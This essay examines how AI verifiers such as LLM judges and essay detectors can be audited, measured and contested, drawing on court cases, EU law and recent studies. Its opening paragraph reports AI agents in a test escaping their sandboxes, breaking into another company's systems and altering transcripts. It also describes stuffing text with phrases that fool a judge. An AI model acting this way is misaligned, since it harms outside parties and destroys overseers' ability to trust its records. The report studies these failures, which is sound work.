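Even well-placed investigators can lack this access. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, but they couldn't send any new questions to the main model involved. The agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page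 report, and adds that the tools for such a case are still immature.

Anthropic ran an exercise to practise audits. One team trained a model with a hidden defect and gave the model and a sample of its training data to four other teams, who had to identify the defect. Few customers could obtain either the model or such a sample from a vendor.

The hospital doesn't have to save activations with each verdict, because anyone who has the weights can recompute them later by running the model on the saved prompt and the judge's saved output. Saving them would take about 1.3 megabytes per token for a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, at two bytes per number, or 13 gigabytes for a check of 10,000 tokens. Because the saved text fixes every token, small rounding differences can't change the answer, as they can when the model writes a new one. The saved text must include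 all of the judge's working, which some vendors withhold, and the vendor must still have the weights.

If the judge's weights are downloadable, the hospital can give an auditor everything, including the weights. If they aren't, the hospital's contract could require the vendor to run tests that the auditor designs, which would keep the weights with the vendor. If the vendor only ran its own tools and sent back a paragraph about the apixaban verdict, the hospital would face the bouncer problem again.

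The auditor can reduce that risk by mixing the disputed summary with others whose verdicts have a known cause. For example, the auditor could add a misleading header to ten summaries and confirm that each verdict changes when the header is removed. The vendor would then explain the verdicts on all the summaries without knowing which ones the auditor had prepared. If its explanations identified the header in nine of the ten, the auditor would have some reason to believe its account of the apixaban verdict, though mainly for causes like those tested.

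## Whether a measured error rate can replace an explanation

An auditor who can't look inside the judge can still count its mistakes. Instead of an explanation, the vendor might therefore tell the hospital that reviewers compared many of the judge's verdicts with patients' charts and found few errors. This reasoning relies on what philosophers call reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people generally take this attitude to machine learning without noticing it.

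The argument for accepting an opaque verifier with a known error rate has three premises:

1. Medicine rightly uses treatments that work for unknown reasons.
2. Human experts are opaque too, and people accept their decisions.
3. A good track record is enough reason to believe what a process produces.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works. Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On the view that measured accuracy can replace an explanation, a hospital that chooses a well-explained judge over a more accurate one puts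 patients at risk.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Even an unchanged algorithm can go wrong when the world changes. In their example, a toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one district, and an algorithm learns to treat the postcode as a warning sign. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still overestimates the risk, and patients have unnecessary surgery.

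A defender can reply that a hospital could test a fixed version of the judge for one use and retest it after every change, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This works only if the hospital knows about the changes, and vendors of hosted models often don't announce them.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, raise the practical objection that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. If ward doctors ignore warnings they don't understand, the judge's accuracy does patients little good. The hospital can test for this by counting errors in the summaries that doctors release, as well as in the judge's verdicts.

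### Experts who can't fully explain themselves

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) call the human brain "largely a black box". People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations of algorithmic decisions, but they want the kind that people give one another, in terms of beliefs and goals, rather than a description of the machinery.

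Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, respond with the example of the Boeing 737 Max. On Lion Air Flight 610, a faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and software pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Explained in terms of beliefs and goals, the software "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That explanation leaves out the design flaw, a heavy reliance on one sensor. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design much more easily than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think it is fair to expect more of programs.

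Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, adds that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems differ widely and change fast. Experience with many doctors therefore helps predict the next one's behaviour, but an AI judge's record may not predict how its successor will behave. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive versions of two families of AI judges on four datasets. Only one step, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion, brought a robust improvement. The position and length of the answers still influenced stronger judges, though less than weaker ones.

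Measuring each version separately can answer Hill's point without an explanation. The Boeing case is harder to answer because it resembles the apixaban case, where the fault was also outside the neural network, in the search index. The comparison with human experts may excuse a vendor from explaining the network, but not from documenting the system around it.

### A process with a good record

In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek compare a trustworthy computer simulation to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup is a reason to expect another only if the machine is reliable, because an unreliable machine makes a good cup by luck. Durán and Jongsma apply this theory, *computational reliabilism*, to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Their imagined system, dose-AI, calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because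 dose-AI usually gets doses right, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

Evidence of reliability can include comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result depends on simplifications in the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. But Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief in the result is not enough to justify treatment, because the doctor and patient still have to weigh risks and values.

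When a doctor and a system disagree, the theory suggests following whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that in many high-stakes settings nobody knows which is more reliable.

An error rate also does not describe the errors. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that rigorous science needs information about the nature and source of a model's errors, and Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, lists opacity about errors among the theory's three main problems. A 1% error rate would be a nuisance to the hospital if the errors were misspelt ward names, but dangerous if they were wrong doses.

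The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that a single grave error can be reason enough to stop trusting an algorithm, even if its success rate hardly changes. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck, and the earlier evidence of reliability still holds. If it does recur, investigators should check whether that evidence was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Durán's examples include NarxCare, US software that assesses patients' use of prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, a possibility nobody had allowed for when assessing the software's reliability.

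In the apixaban case, rerunning the judge on the 14 saved chart entries would reproduce the pass, so the error would count as systematic. The missing evidence would be the postponed test on changed medication orders. Durán's test gives this result only when the judge is rerun on the saved entries, not on the rebuilt index.

Defenders of the third premise now ask for much more than a measured error rate. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept that people can add and rank kinds of evidence, and they expect physicians to be able to assess whether an output is reasonable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts institutional practices that make reliability "contestable, auditable, and corrigible" as part of the evidence. A hospital that accepted this version of the argument would still need most of the records an auditor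 wants.

### How base rates change the meaning of a verdict

Suppose a detector flags 80% of machine-written essays and 1% of essays that students wrote themselves. How often its accusations are right also depends on the *base rate*, the share of essays that are machine-written. If *s* is the share of machine-written essays it catches, *f* the share of honest essays it flags and *b* the base rate, then

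share of accusations that are right = *sb* ÷ [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

For 10,000 essays, the numbers are as follows.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays | 1,000 | 200 |
| Machine-written essays flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Honest essays flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 90% | 62% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. A school that takes "1% false alarms" to mean "99% of accusations are right" would be badly wrong in either case, and at the lower base rate 38% of the accused students are innocent.

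The same arithmetic applies to certificates. Suppose the hospital's judge fails 80% of faulty summaries and 1% of good ones. If 2% of 10,000 draft summaries are faulty, the judge passes 40 faulty drafts and 9,702 good ones, so 0.4% of the certificates are false. If a new drafting system raises the share of faulty drafts to 10%, 2.2% of the certificates are false, although the judge hasn't changed. When only 2% of drafts are faulty, even a judge that passed everything would issue 98% true certificates. The hospital should ask what share of faulty summaries the judge catches, as well as its overall accuracy.

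### What 300 clean certificates prove

Suppose independent reviewers compare 300 randomly chosen certificates with the full charts and find no false ones. If the true rate of false certificates is *e*, the chance of this result is (1 − *e*)^300. That chance is about 5% when *e* is 1%, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If reviewers check *n* certificates and find none false, the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, so lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 certificates with none false. One false certificate among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. At a rate just under 1%, a hospital that issues 10,000 certificates a year would still issue almost 100 false ones.

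This limit covers only cases like those in the sample. If doctors change the dose of a blood thinner for 5% of patients, the sample contains about 15 of them. Finding no errors among those 15 shows only that their error rate is probably below 18%, because 0.82^15 is about 5%. To get a limit of 1% for these patients, the hospital would have to review 300 of their certificates.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers find every error. If they miss half of the false certificates, the limit doubles to about 2%. Reviewers who saw only the chart entries that the judge received would have missed the apixaban error, however many certificates they checked.

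### When the measured rate no longer applies

A measured error rate can become outdated when the inputs change, even if the verifier stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examined the shortcut of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and reusing them for another model. Even moderate differences between the models materially distorted estimates of accuracy, and distorted comparisons between models even more. The hospital would therefore need to measure its judge's error rates again after replacing the drafting system. Statistical corrections help only in part, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves two problems to future research: error rates that vary with the difficulty of an example, and base rates that change after the judge goes into use.

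A measured error rate is also reliable only if nobody is trying to get past the verifier. A job applicant who has access to an employer's screening model can rewrite a résumé until it passes. If the model wrongly passes 1% of unsuitable résumés and each version is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 versions passes is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. An applicant who learns from each rejection will have a better chance.

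AI systems that generate many candidate answers create the same problem without any intent to deceive. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits a randomly chosen answer from those the verifier accepts. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate is correct, *t* the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

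*tp* ÷ [*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

If 1% of a model's attempts at a hard task are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, only 48% of accepted solutions are correct. More attempts make it more likely that some solution passes, but they can't raise the chance of ending up with a correct one above 48%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports a related effect in programming tasks. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and their solutions to the remaining hard ones were more likely to pass the tests despite being wrong. Proof checkers largely avoid the problem because, unless the kernel is flawed, they practically never accept an invalid proof.

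A judge may also share errors with the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade one another's answers and found that a judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. If the hospital's judge and drafting system are built on the same model, both may misread the same abbreviation, and an error rate measured on another system's drafts won't reveal this shared error.

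Adding judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine judges were correlated. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r*, the effective number of independent judges is

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Adding a different type of verifier may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster, and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. If the hospital bought eight more judges and all nine passed a summary, it would have much less assurance than from nine independent checks.

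Finally, measuring an error rate requires correct answers to compare the verdicts with, and for some requirements people don't agree on the correct answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges with a basic prompt were right on 96.6% of items overall but only 61.8% of ambiguous ones. The ambiguous items made up roughly 8% of the total and accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. With the longest instructions, accuracy on ambiguous items rose only to 66.3%, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

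Disagreement among people also limits how low a measured error rate can go. Suppose two clinicians disagree about 15% of sentences, roughly the level in the VeriFact study. Any judge must contradict at least one of them on each of those sentences, so its error rate, averaged over the two, is at least 7.5%. A vendor could report a lower figure by leaving out the disputed sentences, but those are the ones a hospital most needs help with.

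### A benchmark for judging against principles

Regulators sometimes choose requirements that leave room for judgement. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires advertisements for investments to be "fair, clear and not misleading", a standard that an advertisement can fail even if it includes every compulsory warning. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

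*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, August 2026) tests how well automated methods apply these two principles to 168 invented advertisements for cryptoassets. The four axes are accuracy, robustness to paraphrase, robustness to deliberate gaming, and calibration. The collection has 100 ordinary advertisements, 30 paraphrases, 28 texts stuffed with phrases that point to the wrong verdict, and 10 borderline cases. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote each text to fit a verdict chosen in advance, which served as the correct answer. The same model was the main judge.

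A judge is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. If a judge states 95% confidence in 100 verdicts and 70 of them are right, the error is 0.25. Sarkar's judge had an error of 0.22 to 0.27. A correction curve fitted to 20 advertisements reduced the error to between 0.04 and 0.10 on the others, but the curve has to be fitted again if the advertisements change.

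| Result for the main judge | Fair, clear and not misleading | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary advertisements | 96% | 74% |
| Accuracy on phrase-stuffed advertisements | 92% | 27% |
| Calibration error after correction | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Agreement with a second judge, ordinary advertisements (kappa) | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Agreement with a second judge, phrase-stuffed advertisements (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.16 |

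Sarkar inserted statements such as "Client can absorb a total loss" into advertisements that broke the Consumer Duty, and the judge counted them as evidence that the firm had complied. The vaguer phrases inserted for the other principle, such as "presents a fair picture", had little effect. A firm could exploit this by adding the right sentences to its advertisements without treating its customers any better.

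Sarkar blames the judge rather than the test texts, because a second judge from another model family, Kimi K2.6, often disagreed with the first on the stuffed advertisements. But the two judges also disagreed fairly often on ordinary Consumer Duty advertisements, and disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. No outside expert checked the labels, and each result for stuffed advertisements rests on only about 14 texts. The figures for ordinary advertisements omit the 7% to 16% of cases in which the judge's answer was unreadable. The drop from 74% to 27% is large enough to be a serious warning, but its exact size is uncertain.

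Sarkar calls the judge "a strong baseline, not a deployable assessor". It was the most accurate method on ordinary advertisements, but its explanations are narratives. Sarkar wants a regulator to be able to trace an assessment to particular examples and calculate how the assessment would change if each were removed. The judge's confidence scores are uncorrected and it is vulnerable to gaming, which are further reasons not to rely on it alone.

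The paper also proposes a traceable method, which compares each advertisement with stored examples and reports exactly how much each example contributed to the decision. But on ordinary advertisements, its versions were right only 50% to 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. A regulator choosing between the two methods would have to give up either traceability or accuracy.

### Whether to use the judge and whether a certificate was right

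Error rates are the right kind of evidence for the hospital's quality office, which has to decide whether to use the judge at all. If 2% of 10,000 drafts are faulty, then at the rates assumed above the judge would stop 160 faulty summaries and send 98 good ones for unnecessary review. The office can compare these results with what ward doctors achieve on their own, and weigh them against the cost of the reviews. Even a faithful explanation of one verdict would not provide these numbers.

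The daughter is asking about one certificate, so it would not help her to hear from the vendor that 99.6% of certificates are right, even though that is true. If the hospital knows only that the judge passed the summary, 0.4% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that her certificate is false. If it also knows that a doctor changed the dose of a blood thinner, the relevant group is much smaller, and the 300-certificate audit rules out only error rates above 18% for that group. Once a pharmacist finds the order from day four, neither figure matters, because the hospital then knows the certificate is false.

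A true certificate can also be unreliable. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) discusses the view that knowledge requires *safety* as well as a good success rate. A belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been false. Suppose another patient on the ward was taking apixaban, and no doctor changed the dose. That patient's certificate was true, but the judge relied on the same outdated index and would probably have passed the summary even if a doctor had halved the dose the day before. The hospital would count this certificate as a success, and a reviewer who compared the summary with the chart would find nothing wrong.

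## How the person affected can contest a verdict

A student whose essay a detector has flagged gains little from hearing that 90% of its accusations are right. The student needs someone to look at this accusation again, with the power to withdraw it. Contestability in this sense has four parts:

1. **Notice.** The person learns that there was a verdict, early enough to act on it.
2. **Access to the grounds.** The person gets the reasons and evidence in enough detail to find a mistake.
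3. **Counter-evidence.** The person can submit evidence, and somebody has to consider it.
4. **An independent reviewer.** Someone other than the original decision-maker reviews the case and can change the result.

The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas restates a similar list that US courts developed for teachers facing dismissal from public schools. Teachers are entitled to know the cause in enough detail to show any error, who the witnesses are, and what they say. They are also entitled to a meaningful opportunity to be heard within a reasonable time, before a tribunal that appears impartial and has some academic expertise. People who review an AI verifier's verdicts need relevant expertise too, because a reviewer who can't read a patient's chart or interpret a detector's score will tend to defer to the verifier.

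### The essay that scored 100%

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history essay that a tutor from a university support programme had helped him with. The professor gave it a zero and filed a violation report because Turnitin, a detection service, had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. According to Newsday, the professor also wrote that the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby. *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* reports that the violation report did not explain how Turnitin had reached its score. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

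On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. He advised Newby to reply that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal two days later and wrote that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

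In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, annulled the finding on 28 January 2026 and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. Despite its name, this is a trial court. Such courts rarely interfere with discipline at private universities. They ask only whether the university acted without a sound basis in reason or the facts, or failed to substantially follow its own rules. The court gave four grounds:

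1. The professor's later email "at a minimum" undermined the accusation on which both the finding and the rejected appeal depended.
2. The university had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct promises. The university had argued that only its separate code of academic integrity applied.
3. The officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
4. The same officer had made the decision and ruled on the appeal, which made the promised right of appeal meaningless.

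The court did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, or on who wrote the essay. Both sides had argued about accuracy, with Newby calling the detection system "not sufficiently accurate" and the university calling it "reliable, accurate and an important tool", according to an earlier Newsday report. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) overstated the result by reporting that the judge found the allegations "completely false", words that Newsday attributes to Newby.

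A university could therefore keep using the same detector with a better procedure. If Adelphi had allowed an adviser, appointed a second person to hear the appeal and explained why it preferred Turnitin's result, only the first ground would have remained. That ground is specific to this case, and it is the most debatable because the professor did not write that his accusation was wrong.

Newby's counter-evidence might not have cleared him either, even if the officer had considered it. Detectors miss some machine-written text, and a student could try ten of them and submit the two most favourable results. The officer could reasonably have given the two results little weight, but was not entitled to ignore them. An adviser could have suggested submitting saved drafts or a statement from the tutor, which might have been stronger evidence.

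Newsday reports that Newby's family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs to contest a finding whose immediate penalty was a workshop. They sued because a second finding could have led to expulsion. The ruling came almost 14 months after the original decision. Few students could afford a lawsuit like this, so the option to sue does not make up for a poor appeals process.

### Scores that teachers could not check

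Newby could run his essay through other detectors, but teachers in Houston had no comparable way to test the scores that threatened their jobs. From 2011 to 2015, the city's school district rated many of them partly with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher's students improved on standardised tests compared with the state average. SAS then divides that estimate by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest category. An expert for the teachers said there was no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but the two results led to different ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated as ineffective.

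The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Texas law already gave teachers facing dismissal a representative, a hearing and the right to cross-examine witnesses, but the teachers could not see the basis for their scores. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which never checked the scores itself. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores.

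The district also would not promptly correct a wrong score. It explained that changing one teacher's data would require paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas concluded that teachers could not verify their own scores without the data behind everyone else's. Job applicants would face the same difficulty if an LLM judge ranked their applications against one another.

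The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but an appeals court held that this was not enough. The saved chart entries in the apixaban case serve the same purpose as the urine samples, and questioning the vendor's engineers could not replace them.

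The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. The court agreed that SAS could keep them. But it held that a public body may not make such serious decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, and that the right remedy was to overturn the policy.

The court let only the teachers' procedural claim go to trial. It rejected their claims that the scores were irrational, too vague and in breach of equal protection. It defined accuracy narrowly, as correct calculation from the right data. On the separate question of whether EVAAS measures good teaching, it held that governments may use "blunt tools". The two sides settled in October 2017. According to a union press release reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as teachers could not independently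 test or challenge them.

The two courts objected to different failures, and neither decided whether the verifier had been right. The apixaban patient would have faced most of those failures at once.

| Part of contestability | Newby | Houston teachers | Apixaban patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Yes | No, nobody told her about the judge |
| Access to the grounds | The score, but not how Turnitin reached it | General descriptions, but not the data or the algorithm | None, although the hospital's file holds the evidence |
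| Counter-evidence | Submitted, but the officer ignored it | A hearing, but no way to test the score | Nobody asked for any |
| Reviewer | The officer who had made the decision | A hearing examiner | None |

The Houston teachers based their case on the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which binds public bodies, while Newby based his on promises made by his private university. A patient at a private US hospital could use neither argument if the hospital had never promised a review of its AI checks.

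### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, for automated decisions of this kind, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

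The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet later sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But according to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information indicated that her credit was very good.

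CK could therefore see that something was wrong, an advantage that people facing the bouncer problem usually lack.

The Court of Justice held that CK can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This explanation is meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, a national court may find it enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

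The word "actually" should matter for LLM judges, because an unfaithful rationale would hardly meet this standard.

An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt the expert's proposal. If a company believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

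In Houston, by contrast, SAS could keep its secrets but the district could not use the scores. The European approach lets a company keep using a secret verifier, but the person affected may have to trust an authority to examine it competently.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to explanation. It applies when a deployer (someone who uses an AI system professionally) bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system that falls under Annex III of the Act, excluding critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give the person clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

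Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers partly automated decisions. But it gives no right to contest a decision, and its right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. A manual from Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), notes that the article does not detail how companies must comply.

The start date of Article 86 is also open to dispute. Under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and no exception postpones Article 86. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Until then, a deployer can argue that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III, as Article 86 requires.

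### Verdicts on texts and decisions about people

These European rights apply to decisions about people, but a verifier usually assesses a text, a program or a proof. A certificate for a software library involves no personal data and no decision about anyone, so a user who loses money because of a bug in the library can't rely on these rights.

Other verdicts affect people indirectly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises *SCHUFA*, an earlier case on credit scoring, as holding that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. A company that supplies verdicts therefore can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving the final decision to its customer.

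Applied to the two main examples, the rights would probably work as follows.

| Right | Student accused over an essay | Patient with the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | Probably includes the detector's score | Includes the chart and the summary, and probably the judge's labels |
| Explanation and challenge of an automated decision (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | Only if staff relied heavily on the score | Doubtful, because the judge assessed a text and a doctor released it |
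| Explanation of the AI system's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Possibly from December 2027, if the detector counts as a high-risk system in education | Probably not, because checking discharge summaries is not clearly an Annex III use |

The patient's lawyer could argue that a doctor who releases a summary one minute after opening it draws strongly on the certificate. But *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* were both about assessments of a person's credit, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend them to a check on a document.

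The patient's most useful right may therefore be the right to a copy of her data. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that personal data can include data an organisation generates itself. A label stating that the chart supports "apixaban 5 mg twice a day" for this patient arguably qualifies. If the hospital gave her its labels and the chart, a pharmacist could find the mistake. But she has to know that there is something to ask for. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22. If the judge's verdict does not count as one, that rule does not require the hospital to mention the judge.

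### True reasons that do not help

People who receive a true explanation may still be unable to use it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. The language model Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by citing only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because it owns a suitable home.

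*Recourse* is the possibility of changing one's circumstances to get a different result. Let *x* be the application, *D* the rule that allows or refuses it, and Δ the facts that an explanation cites, leaving out those that define what the person is asking for. The explanation is *recourse-valid* if there is an application *y* such that

*y* differs from *x* only in Δ, and *D*(*y*) = allow.

In the housing case, an explanation passes this test if it cites both the assets and the home ownership, but not if it cites only the assets, because the family would still own the home. In general, an explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each separate reason for the refusal. Advice to make a different request does not count as recourse, such as telling a student who wants one kind of grant to apply for another.

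The experiment used simplified versions of seven real rule systems. Four control access to computer systems, and three determine eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. Arunkumar V wrote a program that computes exactly which facts lead to each refusal, then asked 20 language models to explain refusals. Each model received the request, the decision and the rules, and answered every prompt five times. Another model extracted the facts cited in each explanation, and the program checked whether changing them could reverse the refusal.

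For refusals with several reasons, 92% to 99% of the explanations from the five strongest models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were recourse-valid. The share was 23% to 70% for eleven small open models. Even the strongest group averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

These figures are optimistic because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal, even if it doesn't recommend that change. In a further test, three of the open models had to tell the person exactly what to change, and following their advice reversed the refusal only 17% to 21% of the time.

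Three LLM judges then rated a sample of 2,800 explanations. They gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for the correctness of the stated reasons. Most explanations did name a real reason, such as the family's assets being too high, so they could get a high rating whether or not they would help anyone. The judges also seem to have been lenient, because their ratings were nearly the same for explanations that named a rule behind the refusal and those that did not.

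The three judges did much better when Arunkumar V asked whether changing exactly the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna rated a recourse-valid explanation above an invalid one about 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92%, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%, where guessing would give 50%. When the question was about correctness, the judges had reached only 56% to 62%. That first question caused much of the failure because it left out what the applicant needed to know.

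Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points among the 14 open models that had scored below 90%. Supplying the complete list of reasons worked best for the three models that received it, which then averaged 95%. An agency that applies its rules with a computer program can produce such a list, so it doesn't need to let a language model choose one reason from it.

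The cases were invented and sampled evenly, so the percentages do not measure how often real applicants receive bad explanations. Only one person checked a sample of the extracted facts. In the three benefit systems, 45% to 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons had no remedy, because they depended on things applicants can't reasonably change, such as citizenship. A helpful explanation would then tell the applicant that no change will work, but the experiment did not measure whether models do this.

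Recourse is different from contesting a decision. The experiment assumes that every refusal is correct under the rules, whereas someone who contests a refusal wants to show that it is wrong. But incomplete explanations hinder both. Suppose the agency counted a family's savings twice and also listed a house the family sold last year. If the agency mentions only the savings, the family can prove that mistake and still be refused because of the house.

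The European approach of telling people how far different data would have changed the result could help here, if organisations apply it honestly. In the housing case, they would have to tell the family that lower assets alone would not have changed the result, which would prompt the family to ask for the other reason.

### Certificates that nobody contests

Newby, the Houston teachers and CK all knew they had received an unfavourable result. But when a verifier wrongly passes something, the person who wanted the certificate has no reason to object, and the person endangered by the mistake may not know the certificate exists. A student whose AI-written essay passes a detector won't appeal, and classmates who lose a prize to that student will probably never find out. In the apixaban case, the ward got its summary approved and the family doctor received a reassuring certificate, but the patient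 knew nothing about the judge until she was bleeding.

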